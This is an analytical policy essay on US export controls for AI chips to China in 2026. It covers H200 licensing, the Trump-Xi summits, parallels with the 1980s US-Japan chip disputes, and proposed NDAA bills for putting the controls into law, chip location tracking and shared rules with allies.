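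Beijing was the main reason. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying in January that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese officials blocked imports at first, then began licensing them case by case. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but that buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Many were to go to Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

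*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) cites Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Letting in small numbers of Nvidia chips fits that aim, since a few companies can fill their most urgent gaps while the rest of the market stays open to Huawei.

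Sales rose in the autumn. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in revenue from the H200 and related chips in China for the quarter it announced on 17 November. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or one in seven of the H200s that BIS had licensed. If the 25 percent applied to the full sale price, the government's share was $600 million.

On the same day, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Huang has since returned and told the committees in December that Nvidia had left behind a Chinese market worth about $100 billion a year.

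For most of 2026, China's import policy did more than American export policy to keep H200s out of China. That has limited the harm from the trade so far, but it does not make the control more durable, because Beijing can change its policy whenever its companies need the chips badly enough.

### The case for selling, and the reply

The administration says the sales serve American interests. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump's claim that they would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers." In a Bureau of Industry and Security announcement, Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. His argument is close to Huang's, that Chinese developers who build on American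 chips will keep needing them.

The claim about manufacturing is weak, since the H200 is made in Taiwan and passes through the United States mainly for testing and taxation. Taxpayers have gained $600 million, which is very little for a government that spends trillions. Kessler's argument is more serious, and it would hold whether or not Nvidia paid a fee. By the first section's test, that counts against calling the H200 sales a pure trade. But the argument works only if China buys the chips in large numbers, and China has not done so.

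Former officials objected that Washington had always refused to bargain with China over security controls. They reasoned that bargaining over one control would invite China to seek concessions on others. Some later events support this concern. After BIS approved the H20, Chinese officials questioned whether it was secure, and they put a second Nvidia chip, also made for the Chinese market, on what amounted to a blacklist. They also reportedly pressed Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 merger approval. Three months later, Trump allowed H200 sales to China.

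Chinese pressure may not fully explain the H200 decision, since Huang had been asking for it too. Washington has also kept its limits on memory sold separately and on Nvidia's newest chips, so it has not agreed to every demand.

Even if China asks for nothing, charging for licences also gives the government a financial reason to approve the next chip. It takes a quarter of the proceeds, and a more advanced chip would bring in more. Trump told the New York Post that he had also thought about the government buying a stake in Nvidia. If it did, officials would be deciding on export licences for a company the government partly owned.

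### Chips at the 2026 summits

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of 2026. In Washington in September, they had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also extended their trade truce, but only until 10 January 2027. On 9 November China extended its pause on rare-earth restrictions by two months, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*.

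Three days before the Shenzhen talks, BIS announced its rule on renting computing power to Chinese-owned companies. An administration that put diplomatic calm first would have waited. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that the Treasury and State departments had helped draft the rule and that both secretaries sat beside Trump at the talks.

The US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and said they would keep the truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Trump appeared to treat China's access to the most sophisticated chips separately from continued sales of weaker ones.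 That would keep the most sophisticated chips out of the bargaining, but officials could still bargain away controls on any chips they classed as weaker.

The renting rule is the best recent evidence that the US is not simply trading the controls away. It will become clearer in January whether this will last, as the truce expires on the 10th and comments on the rule close on the 19th. BIS could soften the rule in response to comments just as negotiators need something to offer. China can also bargain with minerals, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks officials in Beijing attribute the new controls to divisions inside the administration, which gives them reason to lobby Trump and the officials friendliest to China. The two presidents are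 due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What the 1987 tariffs were for

Reagan also let diplomacy affect chip policy, easing some of the tariffs on Japan just before the 1987 G-7 summit. In 1991 the United States gave up the last of them for a market-share clause in the new agreement. Both times it received something related to the dispute, on chip prices in 1987 and foreign sales in Japan in 1991, rather than something unrelated such as magnets.

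A more basic difference is that the tariffs were a penalty. Washington had always meant to lift them once Japan complied, and doing so risked little because it could impose them again if Japan went back to its old ways. Export controls are meant to keep chips out of the buyer's hands, so easing them gives up part of their purpose. After BIS licenses the sale of an H200 to China, it cannot get the chip back if relations worsen a year later.

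Industry was also more likely to oppose trading away the chip agreement with Japan than the AI chip controls. The SIA had monitored Japan's compliance since 1986, and in 1991 officials waited for chip makers and computer makers to agree before bargaining with Tokyo. Either group would have quickly opposed a trade that hurt it. In 2025 the companies most closely involved, Nvidia and AMD, wanted the controls loosened and were willing to pay for it.

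### Would a safety control be easier to trade?

A chip control justified by AI safety is probably easier to trade away than a commercial claim backed by an organised industry. Texas Instruments could tell senators in 1991 what foreign companies sold in Japan and what they expected to sell. Someone who thinks H200 sales raise the risk of an AI accident can't give a comparable figure, and may never learn whether the chips made any difference. The benefit of relaxing the control is easy to see, since a minister can announce that magnet shipments have resumed.

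AI chip controls are in some ways harder to trade away than commercial protections. A company with a commercial claim will usually accept something of equal value, as the SIA did when it gave up the price floors and kept the market-share target. It is much harder to say how much money would make up for a dangerous AI model, so an official who accepts money can be accused of selling out the public. That accusation has had some effect. Members of both parties have attacked the H200 licences, and the administration has not extended the arrangement to Blackwell. But the critics have mostly talked about China's military, so a sale that officials could present as militarily harmless would probably meet less resistance, regardless of its effect on AI safety.

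A safety control could also be traded for a good reason. If China accepted limits on training the most capable models and let outsiders check its compliance, Washington might reasonably sell it more chips in return. That would not be trading the control away, because both the limits and the sales would serve the control's purpose. The AI safety channel and the "minimum guardrails" make such a bargain easier to imagine than it was in 2025. They also make a bad bargain easier, in which China gets chips it can use at once in return for general promises to be careful. American chip makers gained little from the general promises Japan made in 1982 and 1983.

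## What would make chip controls based on AI safety harder to drop?

A law would do more than any other proposal to keep AI chip controls in place, because BIS can loosen its own rules immediately by publishing a notice. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing such a law, but the bill would ban sales of Nvidia's best chips to China for only 18 months, and its sponsors defend it on military and economic grounds. Other proposals, such as location tracking and more inspectors, would make the controls harder to evade but not stop officials from loosening them.

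### Three bills in the defence package

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so members attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In July 2026 senators agreed to add three chip bills to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a press report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) republished. In September, Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) reported that the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the measures.

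Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. A few hours later, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) that the text tightens limits on chip exports to China. The bill had not yet become law.

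Most of the terms below come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which described them four days before the text came out. The earlier length of the ban comes from Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The change in deadlines comes from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger with no legal background.

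| Bill | What it would do | What Congress softened |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and give Congress 30 days to review licences for weaker AI chips | The ban fell from at least two years to 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for AI chips abroad | Deadlines grew longer than in the May 2025 version |
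| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after 150 days for allies to align their rules | A ban on servicing became a requirement to get American permission |

### A ban written into law

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced on 30 April, BIS would have to refuse every licence to send China a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, roughly the ceiling BIS chose in January. The same would apply to any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. This second limit is meant to stop Nvidia from designing new chips to fit just under the first.

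A new chip with the H20's specifications would fall below the bill's limits for an outright ban, but it would still need a licence because the bill also counts memory speed. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), a legal analysis of the House version, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says companies could not design future chips around these rules.

The H200 falls into the group that BIS could still license. At least 30 days before approving a sale, BIS would have to send Congress the application and certify, among other things, that the buyer does not help China's military and that American customers will not face shortages. It would also have to include the analysis behind each certification and any differing assessment by the Director of National Intelligence of how the sale affects America's lead in AI. If Commerce overruled security officials who opposed a sale,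 Congress would have a record of it. Congress lacked such a record when members investigated the Megaspeed affair.

The House version also lets Congress block a sale by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress has had the same power over arms sales since the 1970s. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to use it, none of which blocked a sale.

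He argues that the arms-sales process works earlier and more quietly. The State Department tells the committees in confidence about a planned sale, and usually waits if a senior member objects. But in February 2025 it went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite an objection. An administration that opposed congressional review of chip sales would also have little reason to wait.

The 1980s disputes give some support to putting controls in law. Officials who disliked the dumping case that the Commerce Department brought itself in 1985 found it awkward to oppose enforcing a statute. But the government can work around a law, as it did when it collected its 25 percent on H200s as an import tariff despite the ban on charging for export licences.

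A law can also lock in a number that turns out to be wrong, as the dumping law did with its 8 percent minimum profit. Khawam cites another precedent, the defence bill for 1999, in which Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons because it feared technology was reaching China. Congress did not let the president move them back until the defence bill for 2013, after years of complaints from American satellite makers, and it kept the ban on sending them to China.

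The Senate text tries to avoid this by freezing its definitions of covered chips for 24 months after the administration submits a strategy for winning the AI race. After that, BIS could change them if an interagency committee approved by majority vote and BIS consulted Congress first. The ban has no end date, but officials could eventually shrink it by redefining the chips.

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the ban in the July version as lasting 18 months and reinforcing Trump's existing policy. If the ban starts in December 2026, it will end in June 2028, about seven months before the next president takes office. The original 24-month ban would have lasted at least until the end of 2028.

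### Chips that report their location

A company can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored only on that chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away by cable. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot appear to be nearby unless someone extracts its key.

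The Chip Security Act does not require this method. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and counts periodic visits to the buyer's site as one. Rehman argues that inspectors should arrive at random, because scheduled visits give smugglers time to prepare. The defendants in the December 2026 smuggling case allegedly prepared with replica servers. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its own tracking software, which the government could audit. That would help, but Nvidia would be checking its own customers.

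Better evidence of diversion could make the controls more effective and harder to drop. In 1987, American negotiators used invoices the CIA had obtained from Hong Kong to answer Japan's denials of dumping. Annual counts of missing AI chips would give Congress similar evidence, so it wouldn't have to wait for a scandal. The counts would also support the safety case for verifying a cap on training, although a cap would also require counting chips in the United States and Chinese-made chips.

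Tracking has two serious weaknesses. It doesn't stop a customer in Beijing from remotely renting a chip that stays in an approved location, and buyers may not want hardware that the US government can track. Chinese officials have already raised security concerns about the H20, and if buyers elsewhere share them, Huawei gains a selling point.

### Shared rules with Japan and the Netherlands

Allies matter most for the machines that make chips, because American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate that market. If all three governments apply the same limits, American toolmakers can't argue that foreign rivals will take the sale, as the industry could in 2019, when Washington acted alone in restricting Huawei. Dropping a shared limit would also mean breaking an understanding with governments that had accepted losses to adopt it. Faisal reports that ASML, the Dutch toolmaker, expects China to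 provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year.

To get that agreement, the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their rules. If they do not, Washington would restrict the equipment itself, including the servicing that keeps machines already in China running. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections to the three bills in July.

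An ally that agrees under threat may stop cooperating once the threat weakens, as CoCom's members often did. The Dutch government would have good reason to resent limits on ASML while Washington licenses Nvidia's H200s for China. Shared rules on machines do not stop Washington from loosening its chip limits, because Nvidia and AMD are American and no ally has a vote on what BIS lets them sell. Washington could strengthen its allies' commitment by promising to consult them before loosening those limits, but the MATCH Act's reported terms bind only the allies.

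### More money for enforcement

A larger budget for BIS would pay for inspectors abroad and for staff to check who owns the companies buying chips. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would add to the agency's work with certifications, a strategy and a new scheme for trusted American cloud companies, but it contains no funding for them.

Congress sets spending year by year, so it can easily and quietly cut an enforcement budget. The 25 percent charge on H200s could fund enforcement instead. If it applied to Nvidia's full $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter, it raised about three times BIS's annual budget. But an agency funded this way would lose income whenever it refused a licence.

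Money also helps only if investigators can use it. Insiders say superiors at Commerce stalled some cases, and more staff would not have prevented that. In the 1980s the SIA did much of the monitoring, but today the companies that know most about shipments lose sales when they find a problem. BIS therefore needs investigators whom those companies cannot influence through the investigators' superiors.

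### Published measures of success

Of the pending bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to setting a target. One of its certifications would require BIS to state that a sale will not hurt the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. Officials could publish that comparison every year, along with an estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones.

The 20 percent target shows that a number can keep up pressure but can also mislead, since some Japanese companies reportedly left the foreign chips they bought in storage. The two governments also could not agree on what to count.

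Estimates of China's computing power already differ widely. Khawam writes that the January rule could let in nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. The Institute for Progress estimated up to a million chips, or four times Chinese output. These figures imply Chinese production equivalent to about 450,000 H200s by the first estimate and 250,000 by the second, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

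A deeper problem with using the lead in computing power to judge controls meant for AI safety is that the United States could widen it by building data centres faster at home, without anyone training models more carefully. To judge the controls on safety, officials would have to assess how many months they had gained and what developers had done with that time. Officials could estimate the months, but how developers had used them would be much harder to quantify, and American developers would probably resist being judged on it.

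### An organised group with a stake

IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a Ronald Reagan Institute survey in which 57 percent favoured strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. But if Olson is right, these scattered supporters will rarely lobby for them.

The AI chip controls now have some organised backers. FDD Action, the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign policy think tank, endorses the Senate bill in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation support the House bill. Khawam notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The opponents are organised too. Khawam says that in January about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days in strikingly similar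 words, and two made the same typing error. Nobody has established who, if anyone, paid for the posts.

Congress could strengthen supporters of the controls by giving outsiders a right to petition, with fixed deadlines like those that helped the SIA in 1985. A law could let a research group or company present evidence of diversion and require BIS to investigate and publish its findings within, say, 180 days. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act does not include this right.

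The best-funded supporter could take over the policy, as Micron did when the Commerce Department turned down South Korea's offer in 1993. Anthropic and other AI developers, which have a commercial interest in keeping chips from China, might press for rules that also hurt smaller American competitors. In 1991 the CSPP bargained with the chip makers. Safety groups would need enough money of their own to bargain in the same way with both Nvidia and the AI companies.

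### A safety purpose in the law

The certifications in the April text cover military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses, as well as American supply and leadership, but not whether a sale makes an AI accident more likely. The text also orders a strategy for winning the race against China, a race that many people worried about safety would like to slow down. Congress could instead add preventing catastrophic AI accidents and misuse to the purposes of the Export Control Reform Act, and require BIS to assess those risks before it loosens a limit.

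Statutory wording can matter, as the SIA found after Congress defined "unreasonable" in 1984. A safety clause might similarly give committees and outside experts a standard to hold BIS to. Courts would help less, because the export control statute exempts most BIS decisions from the usual judicial review.

But officials can use a broad safety purpose to justify selling chips. An official could combine BIS's leadership argument for the H200 sales with Huang's claim about open models, and say that selling chips to Chinese developers of open models serves safety. To have much effect, the clause would have to name specific risks and require evidence about them.

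### The case for narrow or expiring controls

Khawam objects to the ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act because it reflects the fears of one political moment and could outlive the reasons for it, since Congress rarely repeals laws. He would put the best chips through the same notice and review as the H200. He thinks the arms-sales law has lasted 50 years partly because it sets a process and leaves the outcome open.

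Safety controls could well prove mistaken, for example if they mainly pushed China towards chips that outsiders cannot count. Limiting them to the chips that matter most for training the largest models would reduce that risk and leave inspectors fewer shipments to follow. An expiry date would force supporters to produce evidence to renew them. The 1986 agreement had one, and buyers got rid of the price floors when it was renewed in 1991.

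An expiry date also favours those who want the control to end, since they need only stop Congress from acting, and foreign negotiators know when to make an offer. The government cannot recover chips once it has allowed their export, which is a good reason to make those who want to loosen a limit justify the change. The argument is weaker than it seems, though, because the government also could not undo any growth in China's chip industry that the limit encouraged. A compromise would be to require a public review every two years and keep the limit in force unless officials show that it has stopped working.

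### One limit, written two ways

Suppose that early in 2027 the US government bars sales to China of chips with a TPP above 21,000, because it thinks nobody should train the most capable models without outside safety tests. Suppose first that BIS does this by rule. In 2028 factories catch up with demand, and Nvidia has chips it cannot sell. American cloud companies, which had wanted scarce chips kept at home, lose interest in the ban, as computer makers lost interest in US Memories when DRAM prices fell. Nvidia asks for a higher limit, and BIS can grant it by publishing a notice, without first taking public comment.

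China then offers at a summit to keep exporting rare earths, and BIS suspends what is left of the rule for a year, as it did with its rule on subsidiaries in November 2025. The president who takes office in January 2029 then announces that the government will not enforce the rule, as happened to the AI Diffusion Rule within four months of the last change of president. Officials have to give a reason each time, but they never have to explain why untested models have become less dangerous.

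If Congress wrote the same limit into law, on the model of the April text, Nvidia would have to win votes to change it when the glut came, probably through the next defence bill, and its opponents could see what it was asking for. Licences for weaker chips such as the H200 would probably still multiply, because BIS has to certify that selling them will not leave American customers short, which is hard to do in a shortage and easy in a glut.

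The president cannot offer the best chips at the summit because the April text contains no waiver, but he can offer more of the weaker ones or quietly delay enforcement. Critics can make either step politically harder, as Senate Democrats tried to do during the September 2026 meeting, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). But they would need two-thirds of both chambers to block a licence over a veto.

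The new president could get around the law in two ways. If the freeze on definitions has ended, as it would have under the 18-month version, his appointees can vote to raise the limit. He could also decline to enforce the law. In 2024, Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it on his first day back in office, then extended the pause several times. Companies that sold chips during such a pause would still risk prosecution by a later government, so the law might restrain them more than it restrains the president.

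Trading chips for safety commitments would also be harder under the law than under the rule. If China agreed at the summit to let inspectors check its largest training runs, a president working under a BIS rule could offer chips in return immediately. Under the law, he would have to ask Congress first, and China might not trust him to deliver. Congress could include an exception for sales under a verified safety agreement that both chambers had approved. The exception would be slow to use, but it would not let a president trade chips for magnets or a share of Nvidia's revenue.
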